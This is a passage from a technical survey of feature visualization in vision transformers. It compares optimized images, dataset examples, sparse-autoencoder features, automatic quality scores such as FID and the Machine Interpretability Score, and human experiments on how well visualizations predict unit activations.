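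The same study's analysis of whole token vectors, which doesn't depend on optimized images, better supports a progression. Nguyen and colleagues projected the patch tokens of photographs onto two dimensions at levels 0, 6 and 11, and dog patches and cat patches formed increasingly separate clusters. This suggests that deeper tokens carry more information about object type, but it doesn't establish that any single channel detects dogs.

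### Combining the image with photographs and an activation map

An optimized image fits many descriptions of what a channel responds to. To narrow them down, Ghiasi and colleagues look at the ImageNet photographs that activate the channel most and map the channel's activation at each patch of these photographs.

For one channel in layer 5, the optimized image looked like gravel. The validation photograph that activated the channel most showed a lizard on a pebbly road. The activation map was bright on nearly all the rocky patches and dark on the lizard, so gravel describes the channel better than lizard does. The photograph alone would fit either description equally well. For a channel in layer 6, the optimized image combined grass and snow. The photograph that activated this channel most showed a wolf, and the activation map was bright only in the background.

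The three pictures also don't show whether the grass-and-snow channel responds only to grass and snow together or to either one alone. Testing it on photographs of a green lawn and of an unbroken snowfield would help to distinguish these possibilities. Because researchers usually inspect only the photographs with the highest activation, they may miss moderate responses to something else, such as sand or coarse fabric.

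For one channel in the last layer, the optimized image and the photograph both indicated that the channel responds to shopping carts, but its activation was fairly uniform over the whole photograph, so the activation map does not show where the cart is. Ghiasi and colleagues take this uniformity as a sign that the last layer spreads information across all tokens, much like the average pooling at the end of many convolutional networks.

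The linear head uses only the class token, so the last feed-forward layer's activations at the patch tokens have no effect on the logits. An objective that sums a channel's activations over the patches maximizes these values. The resulting image may still represent what the channel does at the class token, since the last attention layer makes the tokens similar, but maximizing the channel's value at the class token would be safer.

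To measure how local the channels are, Ghiasi and colleagues took the photographs that activated each one most and counted a patch as active if its value exceeded 0.5. They blacked out all inactive patches, then a growing share of the active ones, and measured how much activation remained. If the activation at each patch depends on what that patch shows, blacking out 30% of the active patches should leave about 70% of them active. Activation fell linearly in this way in every layer except the last.

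This is stronger evidence than a few attractive maps, but it doesn't rule out all dependence on context. For example, blacking out the inactive patches may already lower the count while the rest of the curve stays straight. A bright patch shows where a channel is active, but the cause of that activity may be elsewhere.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied features that sparse autoencoders extract from CLIP's ViTs. They used attribution to trace each activation back to the patches that drive it, and found that these often differ from the patches where the activation is highest. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better description. Inserting the patches chosen by attribution into an image restored the activation more effectively than inserting the patches where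 it was highest. These results are for sparse-autoencoder features, not feed-forward channels, but the mismatch occurs in both because attention has already mixed information across the image.

An optimized image could show the context a channel depends on, because the gradient passes back through the attention layers to every pixel. If eyes and a nose increase the activation at the mouth, gradient ascent can add them. Summing the activation over patches may make this less likely, since an image full of mouths, each with just enough context, could score higher than one large face. For a feature that depends on context, it would be worth maximizing the activation at a single patch and checking what appears in the others.

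### CLIP channels for "morbidity" and "music"

Ghiasi and colleagues also examined ViTs from CLIP, which were trained with captions instead of class labels. The optimized image for one channel in layer 10 resembled skulls beside tombstones. The ImageNet photographs that activated this channel most strongly included bloody weapons, zombies and skeletons, which have little in common in colour or shape, and Ghiasi and colleagues describe the channel as responding to morbidity. They describe another channel in layer 10 as a music channel. Its optimized image showed a disco ball, and the photographs that activated it most strongly showed boomboxes, speakers, a record player, recording equipment and a performer.

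In both cases, the optimized image alone would have suggested too narrow a label. Suppose skulls can raise the morbidity channel's activation to 12, zombies to 11 and bloody weapons to 10 (invented figures). Once gradient ascent has begun to form skulls, improving them raises the activation more than starting a zombie would, so the final image shows only one kind of content the channel responds to. Running the optimization from several starting points, or optimizing several images jointly, might find the others. A search over photographs shows them more readily because it ranks images that already differ.

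Dataset examples can also change the interpretation of an optimized image. For one CLIP channel, the optimized image showed a crowd of people, but the photographs that activated the channel most strongly contained many copies of other objects. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that the repetition matters more than the type of object. The evidence for this comes from the photographs rather than the optimized image, because maximizing a sum over patches favours repetition whatever the channel responds to.

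The abstract labels need more support. For the morbidity channel, the published figure shows seven of the ten strongest photographs, and people can often find a common theme in seven pictures. A label is more convincing if it predicts the response to new images. If the channel responds to morbidity, a hearse and a funeral wreath should activate it, but a splash of red paint or a skull-shaped white bowl should not. The dataset examples also come from ImageNet, so themes that ImageNet rarely covers are unlikely to appear among them.

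Some of the CLIP channels have simpler explanations. One in layer 5 had an optimized image with sharp boundaries, and the photographs that activated it most strongly consisted of separate pictures placed side by side. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that it may help match images to captions such as "before and after" or "step-by-step". It could also just detect straight borders between pictures. Such borders often occur with those captions, so the channel could help with this matching without representing anything about time or sequence.

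Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the conceptual channels to training with language, and did not find them in ViTs trained only as classifiers. But CLIP's training images also differ from ImageNet's in number and variety. Comparing two ViTs trained on the same images, one with captions and one with class labels, would isolate the effect of language.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A channel that responds to skulls, zombies and weapons might represent one broad concept, or it might take part in several separate but related features. These cases are hard to tell apart using only optimized images and photographs that activate that channel, because a network can store features as directions that involve many channels. When a network represents more features than it has channels, which is called superposition, those directions have to overlap.

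A layer with two channels can illustrate the problem. Let it store gravel as (1, 0), snow as (0, 1) and wheels as (0.7, 0.7). The first channel's activation is 1 for a gravel patch and 0.7 for a wheel patch. An image optimized for that channel may show gravel, or gravel mixed with wheels, and no single channel stands for wheels. To recover all three features, take the dot product of the patch's activations with each direction, subtract 0.7 and set negative results to zero:

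| Contents of the patch | Channels | Gravel | Snow | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | (1, 0) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Snow | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Wheels | (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Gravel and snow | (1, 1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The readout works for patches with one feature but fails for the patch with two, where it falsely detects wheels. Superposition is therefore practical only if few features occur together.

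An SAE learns the directions and thresholds from data. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, write it as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

where $h$ is an activation vector of the ViT, each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. Training brings $\hat h$ close to $h$ while limiting how many entries of $z$ are active. The number of entries can be much larger than the number of coordinates in $h$. For visualization, the researcher maximizes one entry $z_k$ in place of one channel. The gradient passes through the encoder and then through the ViT to the image.

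This substitution does not guarantee a clean image. In the table, the wheels feature has an activation of 0.28 on a wheel patch but 0.7 on a patch with gravel and snow. Gradient ascent could therefore produce gravel and snow for a feature that responds to wheels in ordinary photographs. The SAE learned its thresholds from photographs, in which such combinations may be rare, but gradient ascent can produce images unlike photographs. It is therefore worth checking optimized images of SAE features against dataset examples too.

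Järve and colleagues warn that SAE features may differ between training runs, and that an SAE may split one concept across several features or mix several concepts in one feature. They treat the features as candidates, some of which people may not be able to describe simply. An image optimized for "feature 31" therefore depends on the particular SAE as well as the ViT, and a second SAE trained on the same activations may have no equivalent feature.

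Their experiments also give reason to doubt that a feature belongs to one depth. They trained SAEs on the class token at different layers and stages of training, and compared features by how similarly they ranked a set of images. The layer where a feature was easiest to detect often shifted early in training, more often to an earlier layer than to a deeper one. Deeper layers stabilized sooner and more strongly than shallow ones. An image optimized for a feature in block 6 shows that the feature is detectable there, but the ViT may already have computed it in an earlier block.

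### Optimized images for sparse-autoencoder features

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, combines SAE features with activation maximization as part of a method for editing a model's weights. The objective for feature $k$ with activation $\phi_k(x)$ is

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x\; \phi_k(x) - \lambda_{2}\,\|x\|_2^2 - \lambda_{\mathrm{TV}}\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

Only the target is new. Earlier methods also used the two penalties and the random shifts, scalings and rotations that the program applies at each step.

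Flovik tested the wider method on ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, both adapted to ten ImageNet classes. The optimized image in the paper comes from ResNet-18. It starts as noise, develops circular shapes and ends with the dimpled texture of golf balls. For the ViT, Flovik instead presents heat maps, made by weighting the channels of the patch tokens using the gradient of the feature's activation. They highlight the building for a church feature and the dog for an English springer feature. Like other attribution maps, they locate the evidence for a feature without showing what that evidence is, so they do not establish that the optimization produces readable images of SAE features in a transformer.

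The position of the features makes even the golf ball less informative than it may seem. For the ViT, the SAE reads the class token after the last block, and for ResNet-18 it reads the pooled vector just before the classification layer. Flovik's encoder is linear, with no ReLU, so apart from a constant,

$$\phi_k(x) = e_k \cdot h(x), \qquad s_c(x) = w_c \cdot h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the vector that enters the classification layer and $e_k$ is the feature's row of the encoder. (In the ViT, a final normalization may lie between the two.) Both targets are weighted sums of the same coordinates. When one feature dominates a class, its optimized image is likely to resemble the image for the logit, and Flovik chose features that were strongly associated with single classes. Features in middle blocks, which have no such connection to a class name, would be a harder and more useful test.

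A linear encoder also cannot undo superposition the way the table does. With two channels, any linear readout that gives zero for both gravel, (1, 0), and snow, (0, 1), gives zero for everything, including wheels. The threshold makes the third feature recoverable. Flovik's features can be positive or negative, and he ranks them by the absolute value of their class average. If a church feature averages −3 on churches, maximizing it leads away from churches, so the researcher should minimize it.

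Researchers have optimized images for learned directions in other networks. Fel and colleagues used MACO to visualize concepts in ResNet50. These concepts were the few main directions into which a method called CRAFT had decomposed the activations for each class. They placed each image next to matching crops from photographs, partly to reduce confirmation bias. Zhou and colleagues made diffusion-based images of SAE features in a convolutional DINOv3 model. Both studies suggest that such directions can be good targets, although neither involved SAE features of a transformer.

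Work on SAE features in ViTs often uses real images rather than optimized ones. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains SAEs on individual patch vectors from the residual stream, after subtracting the average vector and scaling each one to length 1. This scaling would also affect optimized images. When a patch's vector $h$ has length 1, its dot product with the feature's direction, $e_k \cdot h$, cannot exceed the length of $e_k$. The ascent would therefore have to raise the feature by bringing $h$ closer to that direction, since making all the activations larger would have no effect.

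*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows the patches that activate a feature most, because whole photographs were uninformative for early layers. Many early features were active in only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one. For late layers, the images' class labels and the feature's effect on the logits were more helpful.

The same sparsity affects the choice of objective. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 at one patch of a typical photograph and 0 at the other 195, for a sum of 10. An optimized image with a weak version of the pattern in every patch, activating the feature at 1 each time, has a sum of 196. Maximizing the sum would favour this unusual image and could obscure what made the single patch distinctive. Maximizing the highest activation over patches, or the activation at one chosen patch, better matches how such a feature behaves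 in photographs. With 16-pixel patches, however, the most informative part of the image may be very small, and the surrounding pixels matter only as far as attention brings their content into that patch.

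## Automatic scores of visualization quality

Researchers made most of the judgements described so far by looking at a small number of images. With automatic scores, they can compare methods over hundreds of classes. These scores all rely on trained networks to compare images, so their values depend on the choice of network. Most work only for class logits, because they compare the optimized image with photographs of the target class.

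### Five scores for class images

Fel and colleagues introduced three scores. Their plausibility score measures how far an optimized image is from photographs of the same class, using activations in the network's intermediate layers. If $h(x)$ is the vector of these activations and $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the set of ImageNet photographs of class $c$, the score is essentially the distance to the nearest photograph:

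$$P(x^*) = \min_{x \in \mathcal{D}_c} \|h(x^*) - h(x)\|$$

A high score means that the image produces network activations unlike those of any photograph of its class. An exact copy of one of those photographs would get a perfect score of 0.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole sets of images. A network turns every image into a feature vector, and the score treats each set of vectors as a Gaussian cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

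$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single feature, this becomes $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$. Suppose the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in photographs, but a value of exactly 5 in every optimized image. The FID is then 4, although each image is typical on its own. FID can therefore detect a lack of variety, which the plausibility score misses. But if the sets contain many classes, FID doesn't detect mislabelled images, since swapping the labels "ladybug" and "pineapple" leaves both sets unchanged.

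Fel and colleagues compute the transfer score by giving the images to six other classifiers and counting how often these predict the intended class. This can reveal patterns that work only on the network used to make the image, such as some adversarial noise.

*VITAL* reports two further scores. The first, accuracy on the visualized model, is the share of images that the model assigns to the intended class. The second, zero-shot recognition by CLIP, measures whether CLIP also assigns the images to that class. The program inserts each class name into 80 templates, producing phrases such as "a photo of a ladybug", and averages the resulting text vectors for each class. CLIP's prediction is the class whose average is most similar to the image's vector. This score can detect images that only the visualized model recognizes.

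### MACO and Fourier images on a ViT

Fel and colleagues compared MACO, which optimizes only phases, with the Fourier recipe of Olah and colleagues and with direct optimization of pixels. They computed each score from 500 class images. The results for the standard ViT were:

| Method | Plausibility (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Average transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1097 | 241.68 | 64% |
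| Fourier | 1817 | 257.81 | 40% |
| Pixels | 1920 | 268.59 | not reported |

All six classifiers were more accurate on MACO images than on Fourier images. Their accuracy ranged from 48% (MobileNet) to 84% (ConvNeXt) on the MACO images, and from 25% (EfficientNet) to 62% (Xception) on the Fourier images.

MACO's advantage is much larger in plausibility (40% lower) than in FID (6% lower). Fel and colleagues give no error ranges, so the FID difference might not persist in a repeated run. They also used only 500 images, which is few for FID because the covariance of 500 feature vectors can describe variation in at most 499 directions, while Inception v3, the network they used, normally produces 2,048 features.

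The MACO images from a ResNetV2 had an average transfer accuracy of 91%, compared with 64% for those from the ViT. The ViT images aren't necessarily worse, because all six classifiers are convolutional. A feature that only transformers learn would lower the transfer score even if the ViT relied on it heavily. A high score can also reflect a bias that the networks share. If every network trained on ImageNet associates dumbbells with arms, an image of an arm may transfer well as a dumbbell.

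### Activation against realism

Fel and colleagues removed the parts of MACO one after another on FlexiViT to find out which ones matter. They also removed the random transformations (augmentations) from the Fourier recipe.

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.68 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| without transparency map | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
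| also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| without augmentations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Without augmentations, the logit more than doubled for MACO and nearly quadrupled for Fourier, while plausibility and FID worsened for both. In the published table, the changes in FID for the crops and the noise have a minus sign, but the FID values rise.

Some loss of activation is unavoidable, because restricting the search to a set $S$ of natural-looking images cannot raise the maximum:

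$$\max_{x \in S} a(x) \;\le\; \max_x a(x)$$

Augmentations have a similar effect, because they favour patterns that work under many conditions.

This trade-off applies within each method, but one method can still beat another on both logit and realism. With augmentations, MACO has a higher logit and better realism scores than Fourier. Without them, MACO's FID is worse (324.5 against Fourier's 312.5). Fixing the magnitudes therefore doesn't improve FID by itself, and MACO's advantage depends on combining fixed magnitudes with crops and noise.

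The transparency map lowered the plausibility score by 46, three quarters as much as the crops did. Fel and colleagues consider its effect insignificant and describe the map as post-processing, but the result suggests that fading out part of a finished image can improve its score without further optimization. Scores also depend on the setup. MACO's plausibility score on FlexiViT was 1473 in the main comparison and 571.68 here, so scores are comparable only within one table.

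No score determines the right balance between activation and realism, but the average logit for real photographs of the class would help. If this were, say, 9, an image with a logit of 5 would contain less evidence for the class than an ordinary photograph, and one with a logit of 12 would exaggerate that evidence.

### When the model predicts another class

Görgün and colleagues compared methods on larger ViTs. Their results for ViT-L-16 show a much wider gap than the comparison by Fel and colleagues:

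| Images | ViT-L-16 predicts the intended class | CLIP's first choice is correct | Correct class in CLIP's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.80% | 68.17% | 92.80% |
| MACO | 44.33% | 3.93% | 10.57% |
| Fourier | 25.30% | 1.67% | 5.13% |
| Real photographs | not applicable | 64.78% | 89.31% |

CLIP classified VITAL's images correctly slightly more often than real photographs, but this doesn't mean they are more realistic. VITAL matches activation statistics from 50 photographs of a class, which favours typical features, while a single photograph may show the object from an unusual angle or partly hidden.

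The ViT could assign more than half of the MACO images to another class because the logit objective ignores the other logits, which can rise too. Leaving the final normalization aside, a change $\delta$ in the class token's vector changes the logit of class $k$ by

$$\Delta s_k = w_k \cdot \delta$$

Similar classes often have similar weight vectors, so a step that raises one class's logit can raise a similar class's logit nearly as much. If the similar class had the higher logit at the start, it may stay ahead. In an example from Görgün and colleagues, ResNet50 gave a MACO image for "Maltese dog" a probability of 41% for "silky terrier" and 20% for "coral reef". These were the top two classes, so the probability for "Maltese dog" was at most 20%, and its logit was at least $\log(0.4127/0.2002) \approx 0.72$ below that of "silky terrier".

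Visual similarity could explain why a model mistakes a Maltese dog for a silky terrier, but not why it mistakes one for a coral reef. Görgün and colleagues attribute such predictions to irrelevant features that mislead the model. Some of these features could come from the filler that MACO's fixed magnitudes add to an image.

The crops may also contribute. Görgün and colleagues made MACO images 224 pixels wide. During optimization, the model processed crops about 56 pixels wide, enlarged fourfold. In the accuracy test, it presumably processed the whole image, with every pattern at a quarter of its earlier width. A pattern that raised the logit when enlarged may have little effect at the smaller size.

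The settings make it hard to judge how much better VITAL is. In the study by Fel and colleagues, other networks recognized 64% of the ViT's MACO images on average, while in the comparison by Görgün and colleagues, ViT-L-16 recognized 44% of its own. For ResNets, other networks recognized 91% in the first study, and the visualized model itself recognized 29% in the second. The two studies used different ResNet versions and image sizes, so these numbers don't contradict each other, but MACO may have performed unusually poorly in the later study. Görgün and colleagues also used MACO's crops and noise for their Fourier images, whereas Fel and colleagues used the ten transformations from the original software.

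High accuracy on the visualized model doesn't guarantee a recognizable image. *Plug-In Inversion*, which minimizes cross-entropy and so directly suppresses competing classes, reached 100% accuracy on ViT-L-32, compared with 89.60% for VITAL. But CLIP recognized only 38.47% of its images, compared with 55.97% of VITAL's. On a ConvNeXt, *Plug-In Inversion* also reached 100%, but CLIP recognized 1.97% of the images.

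### FID and the choice of features

The FIDs in the two studies are not comparable. Fel and colleagues computed theirs with Inception v3, after cropping images from 512 to 299 pixels. Görgün and colleagues used other models and images 224 pixels wide. Their text describes FIDs based on ResNet50 features, but the extended results in their appendix show that the main table uses features from whichever model made the images. The appendix gives both versions:

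| Images | ViT-L-16, own features | ViT-L-16, ResNet50 features | ViT-L-32, own features | ViT-L-32, ResNet50 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 126.29 | 128.02 | 147.33 | 174.31 |
| MACO | 946.96 | 371.54 | 2318.90 | 280.77 |
| Fourier | 990.51 | 447.56 | 1983.09 | 331.86 |

For ViT-L-32, MACO has a worse FID than Fourier when computed with the model's own features and a better one with ResNet50's, although the images are the same. The units of FID are also arbitrary, because multiplying every feature by 10 would multiply the FID by 100.

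VITAL gets a low FID in the visualized model's own features partly because it matches that model's activations to those of real photographs. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with their objective. ResNet50 features are a more independent test for images from a ViT, and VITAL still scores much better than the other methods.

Even that test favours a method that uses photographs. Fel and colleagues excluded methods with learned image priors from their benchmark because such priors inevitably improve realism scores. VITAL has no generative model, but its reference photographs give it a similar advantage.

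### Realism without faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, regardless of how plausible it looks. None of the five scores measures faithfulness. For example, a researcher could present random ladybug photographs as the explanation of the ladybug logit. If the photographs are in the reference set, their plausibility score is 0. Their FID should be low, and most good classifiers, including the model itself, will recognize them. But the researcher chose them without using the model, so the explanation would be the same for any other network.

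VITAL's default class images have a similar problem because they don't depend on the classification head. If a researcher swapped the head's weight vectors for "ladybug" and "pineapple", the images' FID and CLIP scores would stay the same, even though the ladybug logit would now respond to pineapples. The visualized model's accuracy on the images would fall, so accuracy can detect this particular mismatch. But a correct prediction only shows that an image is sufficient to produce that prediction, and an ordinary photograph can be too.

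A faithful image can also get a poor score, for example if it amplifies a faint watermark that the model relies on. Fel and colleagues warn that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well.

### Scoring descriptions of inner units

A channel inside a block has no class label, so most of these scores don't apply to it. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, instead score a written description of a unit. A text-to-image model generates pictures from the description, and the program compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary control photographs. Let $A_1$ and $A_0$ be these two sets of activations. One score, the AUC, is the proportion of pairs in which the generated picture has the higher activation:

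$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A_0||A_1|}\sum_{a \in A_0}\sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]$$

The other score, the mean activation difference (MAD), is the mean activation for generated pictures minus the mean for control photographs, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. Suppose the control photographs activate a unit at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and two generated pictures activate it at 2.5 and 4. The generated picture has the higher activation in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. The MAD is $(3.25 - 1.5)/1.29 \approx 1.36$.

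Kopf and colleagues checked the method on 50 class logits of ViT-B/16, whose correct descriptions are known. Correct class names had an average AUC of 0.99, and random ones 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. They then tested three automatic labelling methods on 50 units in the second-to-last layer. INVERT scored 0.89, CLIP-Dissect 0.78 and MILAN 0.53. Kopf and colleagues note that INVERT may have an advantage because it chooses its labels by maximizing an AUC.

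A researcher could use CoSy to test a description, such as "gravel" or "grass and snow", suggested by an optimized image, but the score would apply to the description rather than the image. In ResNet18, descriptions of units in early layers scored worse, possibly because textures are hard to describe or to generate from text. An optimized image could still show such a texture accurately.

CoSy can also give a high score to a description that is too narrow. For the CLIP channel that seems to respond to morbidity, "skulls" might get an AUC near 1 because pictures of skulls activate the channel more than most photographs do. Zombies and bloody weapons activate it too, but the score would not reflect that. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) checks scoring methods for related weaknesses by removing correct concept labels or adding wrong ones and testing whether the score falls. *LINE* (2026),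 a method for describing units, still uses CoSy as a benchmark.

Görgün and colleagues applied the AUC and MAD directly to optimized images for 90 inner units of ResNet50. As controls, they used the 50 photographs that activated each unit most, so an AUC of 0.5 means the optimized images activated the unit about as strongly as those photographs. VITAL reached 0.56, Fourier 0.31 and MACO 0.26. The low values are surprising for methods that maximize activation, and a mismatch between crops and whole images could again be part of the cause. The scores measure only the strength of the response, so noise that activates a unit strongly could get a perfect AUC.

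### Predicting a unit's response from its explanation

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated a task designed for people. It uses one set of images to illustrate what activates a unit strongly, $E^+$, and another to illustrate what activates it weakly, $E^-$. There are also two new photographs, $q^+$ with a high activation and $q^-$ with a low one, and the task is to tell which is which. In the automated version, a model called DreamSim measures the similarity between images. If $s(q,E)$ is the average similarity between a photograph and a set, the probability of a correct choice is

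$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha = 0.16$. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of $p$ over 20 tasks. (The published formula multiplies by $\alpha$. Since the similarities are cosines between −1 and 1, $p$ could then never exceed about 0.65, well below the reported scores, so $\alpha$ presumably belongs in the denominator.) For example, let $q^+$ have similarities of 0.5 to $E^+$ and 0.3 to $E^-$, and let $q^-$ have similarities of 0.3 and 0.4. The difference is $0.2 - (-0.1) = 0.3$, and $p \approx 0.87$.

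With dataset examples as explanations, the MIS had a correlation of 0.98 with human results across models and 0.80 across individual units. With optimized images, the correlation across models was 0.95, and Zimmermann and colleagues did not report one for individual units. The human results came from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), whose dataset contains more than 130,000 responses. That study found no meaningful relation between a unit's interpretability and how sparse its activations were, so sparsity cannot replace the MIS.

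The MIS comes closer to testing faithfulness than the realism scores, because the unit's activations determine the correct answer. A realistic image of something unrelated to the unit would not help to choose between the photographs. But the task uses photographs with extreme activations, so an explanation can score well while leaving out weaker responses. The task also doesn't test whether the unit affects any prediction. Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. During training, the score rose sharply in the first epoch and then declined as the network became more accurate.

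*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes measures of a unit's dataset examples, including their clarity and whether they have several distinct meanings. If the examples score high for several meanings, one optimized image is unlikely to represent the unit.

Zimmermann and colleagues used dataset examples to compute the MIS for more than 70 million units in 835 models. The model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to score lower. But in ViTs they included only the linear layers of the attention heads. The coordinate axes in those layers are arbitrary, so these averages may be weak evidence about the hidden channels of the feed-forward layers, where Ghiasi and colleagues got their most readable images.

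## Experiments in which people use the visualizations

Automatic scores computed by networks may not match how people interpret an optimized image, so researchers have also tested these images on people. The experiments use three kinds of task: rating how clear or fitting an image is, naming what it shows, and using it to predict which of two new pictures activates the unit more.

Good results on one task do not guarantee good results on another. Suppose a channel responds to grass, and its optimized image shows a sharp, well-formed dog on a lawn. Participants may rate the image as very clear and agree that it shows a dog. When asked to predict whether a dog on a sofa or an empty lawn activates the channel more, they will probably choose the dog and be wrong. Of these tasks, only prediction has a correct answer determined by the model's activations.

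### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested people's predictions about the inner channels of GoogLeNet, the convolutional network that Olah and colleagues had studied. In the main version of the task, each trial concerned one channel. The participant saw nine reference images that activated the channel strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activated it weakly on the other. Two new photographs appeared between them, one that activated the channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly. The participant chose the photograph that belonged with the strongly activating references and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. There was no time limit, and the screen showed the correct answer after each trial.

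The reference images were either optimized with Olah and colleagues' method or dataset examples from the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The program minimized the channel's average activation to make the weakly activating optimized images. As a control, participants also completed trials without references.

The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 channels. The second had 23 participants, covered 80 channels, and also tested simpler displays. The table gives the share of correct answers, with ranges of two standard errors.

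| Experiment and references shown | Optimized images | Dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
| First, nine strong and nine weak | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second, nine strong and nine weak | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second, one strong | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

Without references, the first group scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the optimized images conveyed something about the channels. But dataset examples worked better in every version. In the first experiment, participants made errors 18% of the time with optimized images and 8% with dataset examples, and their correct answers took about 3.7 seconds longer on average with optimized images.

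With the full display, accuracy for optimized images was ten percentage points lower in the second experiment than in the first, while accuracy for dataset examples hardly changed. Expertise probably doesn't explain the drop, because Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between the experts and lay participants in the second experiment. The two experiments used different channels, so the size of the gap between optimized images and dataset examples may depend on which channels a researcher tests.

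The study is also relevant to the concern that published galleries show only the most readable channels. Nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment were hand-picked for interpretability. Participants did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen channels, but the difference was not significant. With so few channels and participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

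Participants also used a slider from −100 to +100 to rate how intuitive the optimized images for three channels seemed as explanations of photographs that strongly activated those channels. Their ratings varied widely and averaged near neutral. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the correct photograph. People can apparently use an image that they would not call intuitive, so a low rating doesn't prove that an image is uninformative.

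### Why dataset examples did better

The test images were photographs, so the comparison may seem to favour dataset examples, which are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to understand how units behave on natural inputs. They add that supporters of feature visualization often count its independence from natural images as an advantage, since it should let the method isolate what a unit responds to. Their results show no such advantage for predicting responses to photographs.

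This reply justifies the choice of test images, but it doesn't show that dataset examples helped participants understand the channels better. Suppose a channel responds to dogs' snouts, and most of the photographs that activate it strongly also show grass. A participant with dataset examples can choose the test photograph with grass and be right without noticing the snout. An optimized image that shows only snouts would explain the channel more accurately, but a participant who saw it couldn't use the grass to choose.

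Dataset examples may also have a real advantage, because they can show more of what a channel responds to. For example, someone who had seen only the skulls in the optimized image for CLIP's "morbidity" channel might not expect a zombie to activate it. Borowski and colleagues encouraged variety among the nine optimized images for each channel, but these may still not have shown everything that the photographs did.

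The strongly activating test photographs ranked between 91st and 110th for their channel, within the top 0.25% of the 50,000, and the weakly activating ones came from the bottom 20. Borowski and colleagues chose these extremes to measure the best performance that people could achieve. Accuracy might be much lower for two photographs with moderate activations, which are more typical of a channel.

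Weakly activating references tended to improve performance, and three participants said these images had been important to their decisions. Borowski and colleagues measured GoogLeNet's channels before the nonlinearity, where activations can be strongly negative. In a ViT, however, the GELU maps strongly negative values closer to zero than mildly negative ones, so the photographs with the lowest activations after the GELU would include none of those that oppose the channel's pattern most. Ranking photographs by the value before the GELU would find them, although the GELU removes most of the differences among negative values before they can affect the rest of the model.

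*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* later used prediction tasks in larger experiments. Its main conclusion is that increasing scale does not by itself make a model's units easier for people to interpret.

### Hiding part of a photograph

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) tested whether people could predict the effect of covering part of an image. If an optimized image reveals what causes a unit to respond, it should help a person judge, for example, whether covering a dog's head will lower the activation. Each trial used two copies of the same photograph, with a square covering a different part of each. The square was placed to make the activation as low as possible in one copy and as high as possible in the other, and participants had to say which copy activated the unit more.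 Matching the scenery helps much less in this task because both test images come from the same photograph.

In a large online experiment and in measurements with experts, participants who saw optimized images were right 68 ± 4% of the time, compared with 60 ± 3% for those who saw no visualization. The images therefore helped, but only by 8 of a possible 40 percentage points. In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, participants who saw optimized images were right 82% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

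If people partly relied on matching scenery in the earlier task, the benefit should be smaller here. But this task may also be harder for other reasons. Covering different parts of one photograph usually changes the activation less than switching from one of ImageNet's most activating photographs to one of its least activating. A person could also know that a channel responds to snouts and still be unsure which of two squares hides more of the relevant detail.

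Zimmermann also found that optimized images had no substantial advantage over simpler visualizations. This is evidence against the common argument that optimization identifies what causes a unit to activate, while strongly activating photographs only show things that occur together. People did not seem to gain any special causal insight from Olah and colleagues' images of convolutional units.

### Predictions about a ViT's class logits

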